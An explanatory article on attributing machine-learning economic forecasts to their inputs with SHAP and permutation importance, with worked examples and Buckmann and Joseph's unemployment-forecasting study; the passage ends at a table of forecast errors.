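# Explaining machine-learning forecasts of economic variables with SHAP and permutation importance, and how far the explanations can be trusted

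## What does it mean to explain an economic forecast?

Economic forecasters estimate where inflation, unemployment, output or asset prices will stand months or years ahead. Most long relied on linear equations, whose coefficients are easy to read. Central banks, governments and international institutions now also use machine-learning models, which learn the relation between past data and later outcomes without a formula fixed beforehand. Such a model may forecast better than an equation, but it can contain thousands of numbers that mean little individually. Attribution methods help explain these models by dividing a trained model's forecast, or its accuracy, among its input variables. An economist can then say how much of a predicted rise in unemployment comes from weak industrial production and how much from falling share prices. The best-known methods are SHAP, which is based on a game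 theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, and permutation importance, which involves shuffling one variable's values and measuring how much worse the forecasts become.

### The forecasting problem

Take US unemployment a year ahead. The rate stood at 4% in November 2026, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), and a forecaster wants to know where it will be in November 2027. The variable to forecast is the *target*, in this case the change in the unemployment rate over twelve months. The variables that the model uses as inputs are its *indicators* (many papers write "predictors" or "features"). The distance from the latest data to the outcome is the *horizon*. If $x_t$ stands for the values of all the indicators in month $t$, the model is a function $f$ that gives the forecast

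$$\hat{y}_{t+12} = f(x_t).$$

Economists call this a direct forecast because it reaches the horizon in one step. The alternative is to forecast one month ahead, feed the result back into the model and repeat.

Buckmann and Joseph (2022) worked through this case in *An interpretable machine learning workflow with an application to economic forecasting*, a Bank of England staff working paper. They picked nine indicators by hand: industrial production, consumption, real personal income, the S&P 500 share index, business loans, consumer prices, the oil price, the money supply and the three-month Treasury bill rate. They also included the latest change in unemployment itself. They used changes in the nine indicators, mostly over three months, because many such series trend upward for decades, and a model trained on the levels of 1970 would face values far outside its training range by 2019.

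Past values of a series are its *lags*, and a model can use several lags of each indicator as inputs. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast the inflation of 2021, uses four lags of each of about 128 series, which makes more than 500 inputs before any summary series are added. Monthly US data since 1959 contain only about 800 observations.

Those 128 series come from FRED-MD, a free database that McCracken and Ng built with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis so that researchers could work from the same figures (*FRED-MD*, 2015). It began with 134 monthly US series on output, jobs, housing, prices, interest rates, money and share prices. The list changes as agencies discontinue some series and the database's maintainers splice others together. The August 2026 edition has 126, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026).

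A flexible model can match the past almost perfectly and still forecast badly, so forecasters judge it on dates outside its training sample. In a *walk-forward* or *out-of-sample* test, they train the model on data up to some date, make a forecast, then move forward in time, add the new months to the training sample and train again. Buckmann and Joseph did this for 359 monthly forecasts, from January 1990 to November 2019, and retrained their machine-learning models once a year. A forecast for January 1990 starts from data for January 1989, so the model must be trained only on outcomes up to that month. Without this twelve-month gap between training and test, the training sample would include outcomes from after the date the forecast starts from.

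Even a test with the gap in place can make a model look more accurate than it would have been in real time, because statistical agencies revise their figures. On 4 December 2026 the US Labor Department cut its earlier job counts for September and October by 78,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). For GDP growth, *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) cites an average revision of more than one percentage point at an annual rate. A *vintage* is a data series as it stood on a given date, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers monthly vintages back to August 1999. Buckmann and Joseph used a single vintage that ends in 2019. Their model of 1990 therefore learned from figures that no forecaster had in 1990, which is why economists call such a test "pseudo" out-of-sample. Data are also published late,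 so a forecaster who has only last month's data and wants a figure for twelve months from now must forecast thirteen months ahead.

### How the models turn indicators into a forecast

A *random forest* is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts months by yes-or-no comparisons. Suppose a tree first splits the months by whether industrial production had fallen over the previous quarter. If it had not, the tree forecasts a change in unemployment of −0.2 percentage points. If it had, the tree splits the months again by whether share prices had dropped by more than 10%, and forecasts +1.5 points if they had and +0.4 if not. Each figure is the average outcome among the training months in that branch. A single tree's forecasts are crude, so a forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each grown on a random draw of the training months and with a random choice of indicators available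 at each split. Since every forecast is an average of past outcomes, a forest cannot predict a value more extreme than any in its training sample.

*Gradient boosting* also combines trees, but builds them in sequence. The algorithm starts from the average of the target, computes the errors that this forecast makes, fits a small tree to the errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the forecast. Then it computes the new errors and goes round again. After step $m$ the model is

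$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \eta\, h_m(x),$$

where $h_m$ is the newest tree and $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small number such as 0.1 that limits the influence of any one tree.

A *neural network* passes the indicators through layers of simple units. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of all the indicators and applies a nonlinear function to it; a common one leaves positive sums unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and a final weighted sum gives the forecast. Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with 130 indicators and two such layers. If the first layer had 32 units, it alone would have 4,160 weights.

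In a linear regression, $\hat{y} = a + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$, the coefficient $b_1$ is the change in the forecast for a one-unit rise in $x_1$, in every month and whatever the other indicators are doing. In the small tree above, the effect of share prices depends on production, so no single coefficient can describe it. A 15% fall in share prices, compared with no change, adds 1.1 points to the forecast when production is falling and nothing when production is rising. An average of the two effects would be wrong in both situations. A forest contains hundreds of such trees, most of them far deeper.

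Economists disagree about how much accuracy forecasters gain by using models that are harder to interpret. Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020), in *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, compared many models over almost 40 years of forecasts and called nonlinearity the "true game changer", especially at long horizons and in times of financial stress. Chi and colleagues found only limited gains from nonlinearity, though they forecast unemployment just one month ahead. When Buckmann and Joseph forecast it a year ahead, gradient boosting had an average error of 0.56 points, compared with 0.61 for a simple equation that uses only past unemployment and 0.64 for ridge regression, a linear model that uses all the indicators.

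The advantage can also disappear. In *LGB+*, Goulet Coulombe (2026) tested standard gradient boosting on US unemployment four quarters ahead. Between 2007 and 2019, its typical error was 15% lower than that of an equation using only past unemployment, but between 2022 and early 2025 it was 46% higher. The later period covers only thirteen quarters, but the reversal matters to anyone who reads attributions, because the methods divide a bad forecast among the inputs in the same way as a good one.

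### Attribution after training

Attribution methods leave the trained model unchanged. The analyst removes or scrambles the information in one indicator, runs the model again and records what changes. The methods differ in how they remove the information and which change they record.

*Local attribution* explains one forecast. In the form that Buckmann and Joseph use, it splits the forecast for a given month into a baseline and one contribution per indicator:

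$$f(x_t) = \phi_0 + \phi_1(x_t) + \phi_2(x_t) + \dots + \phi_N(x_t).$$

SHAP values split a forecast into a baseline plus a contribution from each variable. For example, a forecast that unemployment will rise by 0.8 percentage points, from 4% to 4.8%, might consist of a baseline of 0.1, plus 0.5 for industrial production, plus 0.3 for share prices, minus 0.1 for everything else.

*Global attribution* summarises many forecasts in one ranking. An analyst can obtain it by averaging the size of the local contributions over all dates, ignoring their signs. Permutation importance is always global, since it shuffles an indicator across the whole test period and yields one number. A ranking is easier to communicate than hundreds of breakdowns, but it hides differences between forecasts. An indicator that hardly matters in ordinary months but dominates in a financial crisis may rank in the middle.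 *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete, 2025) gives a parallel from lending: interest rates may matter most for mortgage defaults in general, while the forecast for one borrower depends mainly on an unusually high debt.

### Three readings of a ranking

Suppose industrial production ranks as the most important indicator in a model that forecasts unemployment. A reader may conclude that it changed the model's predictions more than any other indicator, that it contributed most to their accuracy, or that it has the largest effect on unemployment itself. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

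An analyst can work out what moved a prediction as soon as it is made, because that depends only on the model and its inputs. Explaining the model's accuracy also requires the outcomes, and Buckmann and Joseph point out that permutation importance, in its usual form, is unavailable until those outcomes arrive. An indicator can also move forecasts a great deal and make them less accurate. Goulet Coulombe found such a case in forecasts of industrial production after the pandemic. Output of nondurable materials, which had fallen ahead of earlier recessions, pointed to a recession after the interest-rate rises of 2022, but the recession never came. The indicator's importance in the linear part of the model was negative, meaning that shuffling its values there improved the forecasts.

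The game-theoretic rule behind SHAP can divide up any payoff, so SHAP can be used to explain a model's accuracy, as permutation importance does, as well as its predictions. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) applies the rule to the reduction in forecast error, so a group of price data that makes the forecasts worse receives a negative value.

Showing what drives the economy takes different evidence from explaining a model. New claims for unemployment benefit are among the most important inputs to Goulet Coulombe's model of unemployment one quarter ahead, which makes sense because people who lose their jobs file claims before they are counted in the official rate. The ranking describes the model correctly, but the claims reflect job losses that have other causes. If the government made claims harder to file, claims would drop and the model would forecast lower unemployment, but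 employers would go on laying off as many people as before.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction between a loan applicant, who wants to know why a model made its prediction, and a biologist, who wants to discover a relation in nature and is not interested in the model itself. Economists often have the biologist's aim. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), for instance, treats the SHAP pattern between past unemployment and predicted inflation in Canada as a counterpart to the Phillips curve, the relation between unemployment and inflation in economic theory. The pattern describes a trained model, and applying it to the economy requires assumptions about how the data arose. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that no standard attribution method supports a causal reading without such assumptions.

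### Faithfulness and stability

An attribution is *faithful* if it correctly describes what the fitted model does. If it assigns most of a forecast to industrial production and almost none to the oil price, then neutralising production should change the forecast a lot and neutralising oil should change it very little. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness. The attribution must predict the effect of such interventions within a stated tolerance, and the interventions must put the model in situations that its training prepared it for. The second condition is hard to meet in economics, where a careless intervention can produce a month with booming output and collapsing employment.

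An explanation can be plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a human reader, without being faithful to what the model relied on. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes this distinction from the language researchers Jacovi and Goldberg. For example, economists would find it plausible that a model forecast rising unemployment because production was falling, even if the model had relied on something else. There is also no single agreed test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes established measures that can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

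An attribution is *stable* if it changes little when the forecaster retrains the model or the data change slightly. Linear regression gives the same coefficients each time on the same data. Training a forest or neural network involves random draws, so two runs can produce different models with different rankings of the variables, each faithful to its own model. The explanation method can add further instability. García-García and colleagues warn that LIME, which fits a simple model around a single forecast, may explain neighbouring months in drastically different ways even when the underlying model is stable. Stability alone proves little, because a method that always ranked industrial production first, whatever the model, would be perfectly stable.

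### Why policy institutions want explanations

Central-bank economists have used these methods. Badrawani (2025) applied them at Bank Indonesia's research institute in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Approach in Predicting Inflation Using Payments System Data*, and recommends machine-learning forecasts as a supplementary tool for monetary policy. Buckmann and Joseph give three reasons why an institution would want more than the forecast, and an attribution has to meet different requirements for each.

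Decision makers have to justify their decisions to themselves and to the public. If an interest-rate committee cites a forecast of rising unemployment, people will ask for the reasons behind it. A faithful local attribution shows how each input contributed to the model's forecast, but the audience may mistake this for an explanation of what is causing unemployment to rise.

Policy institutions also run several models and need to fit the results into one coherent picture. If two models agree on the forecast but one relies on share prices and the other on consumption, economists will want to know why. Comparing the models' attributions is informative only if the attributions stay stable when each model is retrained, because otherwise the difference may come from randomness in training.

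Finally, a model can forecast badly because it has learned a relation that held in the training sample only by chance. An economist who sees that a model of unemployment relies heavily on an indicator with no sensible link to the labour market has reason to distrust its next forecast, even if its past forecasts were good. The attribution must show what the model actually relies on, even when the model is wrong about the economy, because an explanation that merely looked reasonable would hide the fault.

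## How do SHAP and permutation importance arrive at their numbers?

SHAP treats a forecast as the payoff of a team and the indicators as its players. Lloyd Shapley published the rule for dividing the payoff in 1953, for games in which players gain by cooperating. Players join the team one at a time, and each is credited with the change in the payoff when it joins. That change depends on who joined earlier, so the rule averages each player's credit over every possible order. Several methods had already applied this rule to prediction models when *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought them together under the name SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

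### The Shapley formula

For a model with $N$ indicators, the Shapley value of indicator $j$ in the forecast for month $t$ is

$$\phi_j(x_t)=\sum_{S\,\not\ni\, j}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v_t(S\cup\{j\})-v_t(S)\bigr].$$

Here $S$ is a group of indicators (a *coalition* in game theory) that excludes $j$, and $|S|$ is the number of indicators in it. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. The payoff $v_t(S)$ is the expected forecast for month $t$ when the analyst knows only the indicators in $S$, so the square bracket is the change in the expected forecast when the analyst also learns $j$.

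The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $j$. The members of $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways, the indicators after $j$ in $(N-|S|-1)!$ ways, and all $N$ indicators in $N!$ ways. With three indicators, the weight is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each group with one member, and 1/3 for the group of both other indicators. The payoff of the empty group, $v_t(\varnothing)$, is the baseline $\phi_0$.

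This method guarantees four properties. The contributions add up exactly to the forecast minus the baseline. An indicator that changes no group's payoff receives zero. This includes every input the model ignores, as long as the analyst fills in unknown values without regard to the known ones. Two indicators that add the same amount to every group receive the same value (symmetry). If a forecaster changes the model so that an indicator adds at least as much to every group as before, its value does not fall (consistency).

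Common importance measures lack consistency. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 points for a cough, so cough matters more, and the tree splits on it first. An older method credits each split on the way down the tree, so it considers the features in only one order. For a patient with both symptoms, this method gives cough 40 points in the first tree but only 25 in the second, while the Shapley value rises from 30 to 35. "Gain", an importance score in popular tree software, has the same fault as the older method.

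Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split a prediction into a baseline plus one number per input, only Shapley values combine three properties: the parts add up exactly to the prediction, missing inputs get zero, and the attributions are consistent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* stresses that the theorem takes the payoff $v$ as given. Two analysts who define "unknown" differently can therefore report different numbers for the same forecast, even though both sets of numbers satisfy all three properties.

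### A forecast with two indicators

Suppose a model forecasts inflation, in per cent, as

$$f(L,O)=2+L+0.5\,O+L\cdot O,$$

where $L$ is 1 if the labour market is tight and 0 if not, and $O$ is 1 if there has been an oil shock and 0 if not. The product $L\cdot O$ is an interaction: it adds a further point only when both happen together, perhaps because workers who are hard to replace can win higher wages when fuel prices rise. The two indicators are independent, and each is 1 in half of all months. The average forecast, and so the baseline, is $2+0.5+0.25+0.25=3.0$. This month both are 1 and the forecast is 4.5, which leaves 1.5 points to explain.

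If the analyst knows only that the labour market is tight, the oil shock is a coin toss, and the expected forecast is $2+1+0.25+0.5=3.75$. If the analyst knows only about the oil shock, it is $2+0.5+0.5+0.5=3.5$. Two indicators can join in two orders:

| Order of joining | Credit to $L$ | Credit to $O$ |
|---|---|---|
| $L$, then $O$ | 3.75 − 3.00 = 0.75 | 4.50 − 3.75 = 0.75 |
| $O$, then $L$ | 4.50 − 3.50 = 1.00 | 3.50 − 3.00 = 0.50 |
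| Average (Shapley value) | **0.875** | **0.625** |

The values add up to 1.5, as they must. The term $L$ is 1 this month and 0.5 on average, so it accounts for 0.5 of the gap. By the same arithmetic, $0.5\,O$ accounts for 0.25. The interaction term, the product of $L$ and $O$, is 1 this month and 0.25 on average, so it accounts for the remaining 0.75. The Shapley rule splits that equally between the two indicators, which gives $0.5+0.375=0.875$ for $L$ and $0.25+0.375=0.625$ for $O$.

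A reader can't tell from the two final numbers that the model contains an interaction. A model without one, $f=1.5+1.75L+1.25\,O$, would produce the same baseline, forecast and attributions for this month. Without the oil shock, the original model would forecast 3.0, a drop of 1.5 rather than the 0.625 attributed to the shock.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee proposed *SHAP interaction values* to show the joint part. In the example, the joint part is $4.5-3.75-3.5+3.0=0.25$, and each indicator gets half. It is smaller than 0.75 because it counts only what appears when the analyst knows both indicators; knowing either one alone already raises the expected product from 0.25 to 0.5. The equal split is a convention, but people seem to find it natural. When the same researchers showed 34 people the fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide the added risk, the most common answer was an even split.

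### What stands in for an unknown indicator

In the example, the analyst could average over a coin toss. A real model needs a value for every input, an obstacle that *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (2025) also describes, so the analyst has to put something in the place of the unknown ones. The usual solution is a *background sample* of $B$ months, often from the training data:

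$$v_t(S)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\bigl(x_{t,S},\,x_{b,\bar S}\bigr).$$

Marginal SHAP keeps the indicators in $S$ at their values from month $t$, gives the others ($\bar S$) their values from a background month $b$, and averages the resulting forecasts over the background months. Conditional SHAP instead draws the values for $\bar S$ from their distribution given the values in $S$. The two methods give different results when indicators move together.

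The background has a large influence on the result. Here is the same forecast of 4.5, from the same model, against three backgrounds:

| Background months | Baseline | $L$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, equally often | 3.0 | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| Only months with an oil shock | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One calm month ($L=O=0$) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

SHAP gives oil no credit for a forecast when every comparison month also had an oil shock. The comparison months are called the background, and a different background can give a different answer without either being wrong. Comparing today with the 1970s answers a different question from comparing it with the 2010s, so a SHAP chart is incomplete if its background isn't identified. In a walk-forward test, the background usually grows with the training sample, so an indicator's contribution can change between years even if its value and the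 model's response to it have not.

Some analysts save time by replacing each unknown indicator with its training average. Moudiki, in *Explaining Time-Series Forecasts with Exact Shapley Values*, does this for forecasts of US consumption from income, savings and unemployment. Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026), in *TempShap*, found that this shortcut agreed with averaging over a sample on their weather, electricity and exchange-rate data. The two methods can differ for a tree. The small tree in the previous section forecasts a change in unemployment of −0.2 points if production has not fallen, +0.4 if it has, and +1.5 if share prices have dropped by more than 10% as well. Suppose production fell in a fifth of the background months, and share prices dropped that much in a quarter of those. The average forecast is then −0.025. But average production growth is positive, so the tree forecasts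 −0.2 when every indicator is set to its average, and every explanation would start from −0.2 instead of −0.025.

### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

With $N$ indicators there are $2^N$ groups, and the model has to run once per background month for each group. The Bank of England model of unemployment has ten inputs, which make 1,024 groups. With 100 background months, each forecast takes 102,400 model runs, which a computer can manage. Moudiki puts the practical limit for exact values at about 15 indicators. The 126 series in the current FRED-MD would need about $8.5\times10^{37}$ groups.

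One remedy is to sample random orders. For each order, the analyst starts with every indicator unknown, restores them one by one and records each change in the forecast. Each indicator's average change over many orders converges to its Shapley value, and the contributions add up exactly to the total change in the forecast even after a single order. Zhao and colleagues run each order forwards and then in reverse. If the payoff contains only single effects and interactions between pairs of indicators, one forward and one reverse run give the exact Shapley values, as they did in the inflation example.

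*Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the task into a regression. The analyst runs the model for a sample of groups and regresses the payoffs on 0/1 variables that record which indicators each group contained. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values if each group has the weight

$$w(S)=\frac{N-1}{\binom{N}{|S|}\,|S|\,(N-|S|)}.$$

With ten indicators, a group of one or nine members has a weight of 0.1, and a group of five has a weight of about 0.0014. Very small and very large groups get the most weight because they show most clearly what one indicator does alone, or what is lost without it. The empty and full groups have infinite weight, which forces the contributions to add up to the total. In the inflation example, the two contributions must sum to 1.5 and be as close as possible to 0.75 for $L$ and 0.5 for $O$, the amounts each adds when it comes first. Those amounts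 fall 0.25 short of 1.5, so the regression adds half of the shortfall to each, which again gives 0.875 and 0.625.

Kernel SHAP works with any model, but its results contain sampling noise. Researchers disagree somewhat about how fast the sample must grow with the number of inputs. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, write that it must grow exponentially to keep the same accuracy. In simulations with tree models, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, increased the sample only in proportion to the number of inputs to keep the noise steady. Even so, they estimated that precise values for a medical model with 333 inputs would take almost two days of processor time.

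*TreeSHAP* avoids sampling by using the structure of the trees. To find the payoff of one group, it follows a tree from the top. At a split on a known indicator, it takes the branch that fits the month, and at a split on an unknown one, it takes both branches and weights them by the share of training months that went each way. In the unemployment tree, if the analyst knows that share prices have dropped sharply but not what production did, the result is $0.8\times(-0.2)+0.2\times1.5=0.14$. Repeating this for every group would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead handles all the groups together by going through each tree once and tracking what proportion of the groups of each size reaches each end point.

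For $T$ trees with at most $L$ end points and a depth of $D$, the number of operations falls from the order of $T L\, 2^N$ to $T L D^2$, so the main term no longer depends on the number of indicators, $N$. Lundberg, Erion and Lee explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 inputs, in 0.08 seconds. That speed is a large part of why economists can compute SHAP values for every month of a long test period.

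TreeSHAP has two versions. The one just described takes its averages from the training counts stored in the trees, and the other uses a background sample, as in the formula above. Both are exact for their own definition of "unknown", but they can give different values for the same forest. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which passes contributions backwards through the layers and is faster than Kernel SHAP but only approximate. *Explainable Deep Learning for Price-Trade Dynamics* (2026) uses an implementation of Deep SHAP to break forecasts of share returns into the contributions of past returns and past trades.

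If the analyst draws unknown indicators independently, the SHAP values for a linear regression can be calculated directly. The SHAP value of indicator $j$ is its coefficient times the difference between the indicator's value and its average, $b_j(x_{j,t}-\bar x_j)$.

### From single forecasts to a ranking

The standard global ranking averages the size of each indicator's contributions over all $T$ forecasts:

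$$I_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl|\phi_j(x_t)\bigr|.$$

The inflation model can produce four different forecasts, each in a quarter of all months:

| Labour market | Oil shock | Forecast | $L$ | $O$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | No | 2.0 | −0.625 | −0.375 |
| Tight | No | 3.0 | +0.625 | −0.625 |
| Slack | Yes | 2.5 | −0.875 | +0.375 |
| Tight | Yes | 4.5 | +0.875 | +0.625 |

The labour market scores 0.75 and oil 0.5. The absolute values are necessary because each indicator's signed contributions average to zero, but they remove the direction, so the scores don't show whether a tight labour market raises or lowers the inflation forecast. The scores also don't show how the contributions vary from month to month. In a month with a tight labour market and no oil shock, the forecast equals the baseline because two opposite contributions of 0.625 cancel out.

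Averaging absolute SHAP values into one score most understates the indicators that matter only in rare events. If an independent term in a model adds 2 points in five months out of a hundred and nothing otherwise, its SHAP value is 1.9 in those five months and −0.1 in the other ninety-five, for a score of 0.19. An indicator that moves every forecast up or down by 0.2 would rank above it, though the rare one may be the reason the model is useful. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues saw this pattern in a model of mortality, where medical measurements with a low overall rank were decisive for a few patients. They recommend a plot with one dot per prediction, which shows both the sign and the extremes.

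A variable's contribution can also differ between economic regimes. Chapman and Desai (2022), in *Macroeconomic Predictions Using Payments Data and Machine Learning*, estimated current Canadian GDP and sales partly from payment-system data. The payments data made a small, roughly linear contribution when growth was low or normal, and a large, asymmetrical one when the economy shrank or grew sharply. An average over the whole sample describes neither situation, so separate averages for calm and turbulent periods are more useful, provided there are enough turbulent months.

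### The permutation algorithm

Permutation importance starts from the forecast errors. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, trace it to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. For a trained model and a test period with known outcomes, the steps are:

1. Compute the model's error over the test period, for example the mean squared error. Call it $e_0$.
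2. Shuffle the values of indicator $j$ across the dates. Leave the other indicators and the outcomes in place.
3. Run the model on the altered data, without retraining it, and compute the new error $e_j$.
4. Record the difference $e_j-e_0$, or the ratio $e_j/e_0$.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results. Then restore the column and go on to the next indicator.

Shuffling keeps the indicator's average and spread but breaks its link with the outcome. Fisher and colleagues divide the model's error after shuffling by its error before. A ratio of 2 means the error doubles, and 1 means the model's accuracy does not depend on the indicator. To avoid depending on a single random shuffle, they replace the indicator's value at each date with its value from every other date in turn. A test period of 359 months gives 128,522 such pairs of dates, which is feasible for a fast model. However,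 their statistical results assume that observations are independent, and successive months of economic data are not.

If inflation follows the example model plus random noise with a variance of 0.5, the model's mean squared error is 0.5. Shuffling $L$ changes its value in half of the months. In those months the forecast moves by 1 point without an oil shock and by 2 points with one, so the squared change averages 2.5. Over all months, the error rises by half of that, 1.25. Shuffling $O$ raises it by 0.625. The labour market ranks first again, but these numbers are in squared percentage points and are not parts of a total. Shuffling both indicators raises the error by 1.75, less than the sum of 1.875, because shuffling either one already disrupts the interaction and the sum counts the resulting error twice.

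The two methods can also give conflicting results. Suppose inflation stops responding to oil shocks and now depends only on the labour market, at $2.25+1.5L$ plus noise, while the forecaster keeps the old model. The SHAP values do not change. Oil still gets 0.625 in a month when both indicators are 1, and still scores 0.5 in the ranking. The permutation importance of oil drops to zero, because the real oil data now make the forecasts no more accurate than shuffled data would. If oil shocks began to lower inflation, oil's permutation importance would become negative.

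SHAP values of the forecast are calculated without outcomes, so they cannot reveal such a change. Permutation importance can, but only once the outcomes are known. The same is true of dividing the forecast error by Shapley's rule, as Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) did.

Instead of permuting an indicator's values, forecasters sometimes drop the indicator, retrain the model and compare errors. Fisher and colleagues point out that this compares two different models and does not measure how much either relies on the indicator. If the retrained model can get the same information from another series, the error may barely change, even if the original model relied heavily on the dropped indicator.

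### Several lags of one indicator

Standard SHAP treats each lag of a series as a separate player, so an explanation can have hundreds of entries. It can also hide the fact that the contributions of different lags cancel out. Suppose a linear model contains the terms $0.3\,o_t-0.3\,o_{t-1}$, where $o_t$ is the growth of the oil price, so it responds to changes in that growth. In a month when $o_t$ and $o_{t-1}$ are both 5 points above average, their SHAP values are +1.5 and −1.5. Oil has no net effect on the forecast, but both lags would rank high in a chart of mean absolute values.

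The analyst can add up the SHAP values of each series' lags before taking absolute values, or can treat each series as a single player, so that all its lags are known or unknown together. Jullum and colleagues worked out the second approach. The Shapley formula stays the same, with groups of inputs in place of single inputs, so the amount of computation depends on the number of groups. Putting 50 inputs into 5 groups reduces it by a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

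Adding up the Shapley values of the variables in a group gives the same result as treating the group as one player if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent of each other. Otherwise the two results may differ. Suppose a term $L\cdot O_1\cdot O_2$ adds one point to the forecast when the labour market is tight and oil shocks occurred in each of the last two months, and the baseline is a calm month in which all three variables are zero. With three players, each variable gets a third of the point, so oil gets two thirds. With two players, the labour market and oil get half each. Oil's share is larger in the first calculation only because the modeller entered it twice. In simulations with linear models, Jullum and colleagues found that correlation between groups also made the two results differ, while strong correlation within a group had little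 effect.

Choi, Shin and Shin (2025), in *Vector SHAP Values for Machine Learning Time Series Forecasting*, grouped all lags of a variable into one player. In their simulations, the results were close to the sums of standard SHAP values and took much less time to compute. They also forecast the volatility of South Korea's share index from volatility in 16 countries, and found that treating a whole region as one player gave nearly the same value as adding up its countries' values. The time saved grows with the number of lags. In *ShaTS* (2025), a study of industrial sensors, the computation time for 44 grouped players hardly changed as the history grew longer, while computing every value and summing afterwards became steadily slower.

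A single number per series does not show when the series mattered. *WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues) keeps some of that information by treating blocks of neighbouring dates as the players. The blocks can be fixed, slide along the series, or be split in two repeatedly as long as their contribution exceeds a threshold. On 120-hour hospital records, merging ten hours at a time cut computing time by 80% compared with Kernel SHAP. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) forms players from several related variables over a stretch of time and was tested on financial and other data.

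Zhao and colleagues instead give every value of every series its own contribution, which makes 336 players for 14 weather series over 24 hours. They warn that summing a series' contributions over time does not reproduce the value calculated for the whole series. For a monthly forecast with a few lags, one player per series is usually better, because a policymaker wants to know how oil prices affected the forecast and seldom how the price from three months ago did. The finer division makes sense when timing matters, as it does for traders who want to separate the effect of the latest price change from that of older ones.

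### LIME, integrated gradients and accumulated local effects

LIME generates artificial months close to the one in question, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear regression that gives the closest months the most weight. The regression's coefficients are the explanation. Kernel SHAP uses a version of the same regression, but LIME's users choose the weights by rule of thumb, so LIME's contributions may not add up to the forecast.

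*Integrated gradients* suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly with the inputs. The method moves all the indicators together in small steps from a baseline to their actual values and, for each indicator, adds up how strongly the forecast responds at each step. García-García and colleagues explain that the contributions sum exactly to the difference between the forecast at the baseline and the forecast at the actual values. The method does not work for a forest, whose forecast stays flat between splits and then jumps.

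*Accumulated local effects* produce a curve that shows how the forecast changes over an indicator's range. The analyst cuts the range into short intervals. For the months in each interval, the analyst computes the average change in the forecast when the indicator moves from the interval's lower edge to its upper edge, then adds up these changes from left to right. Because the indicator moves only a short distance from its real value in each month, the method avoids the impossible combinations of values that distort older plots when indicators are highly correlated, according to *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (2016), which introduced it.

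## What does a complete explained forecast look like?

The original worked example is Buckmann and Joseph's unemployment study, published as a Bank of England working paper in June 2022. Its three steps are to compare machine-learning models with simpler ones, divide the forecasts into contributions from each indicator, and test whether those contributions corresponded to later unemployment.

The study's 359 forecasts of the one-year change in US unemployment use the ten inputs introduced earlier. For business loans, consumer prices, the oil price and the money supply, the input is the change in the growth rate from one quarter to the next, so an oil price that rises at a steady rate gives an input of zero.

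Buckmann and Joseph tested four machine-learning models: gradient boosting, a random forest, a neural network and support vector regression, which forecasts from the current month's similarity to selected past months. Every three years they chose each model's settings, such as the depth of the trees, by trying 100 random combinations on blocks of past data. They retrained each model every year on 30 random resamples of the training months, and repeated the whole exercise with ten random seeds. A single "gradient boosting" forecast is therefore the average of 300 trained models.

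### Step 1: is the model accurate enough to be worth explaining?

Explaining a machine-learning model takes extra work, so the study begins by checking whether such a model forecasts better than the alternatives. These are the mean absolute errors, in percentage points of unemployment:

| Model | Whole period | 1990–1999 | Jan 2000–Aug 2008 | Sept 2008–Nov 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
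| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.762 |
| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.762 |
| Autoregression, one lag | 0.608 | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.811 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.481 | 0.886 |

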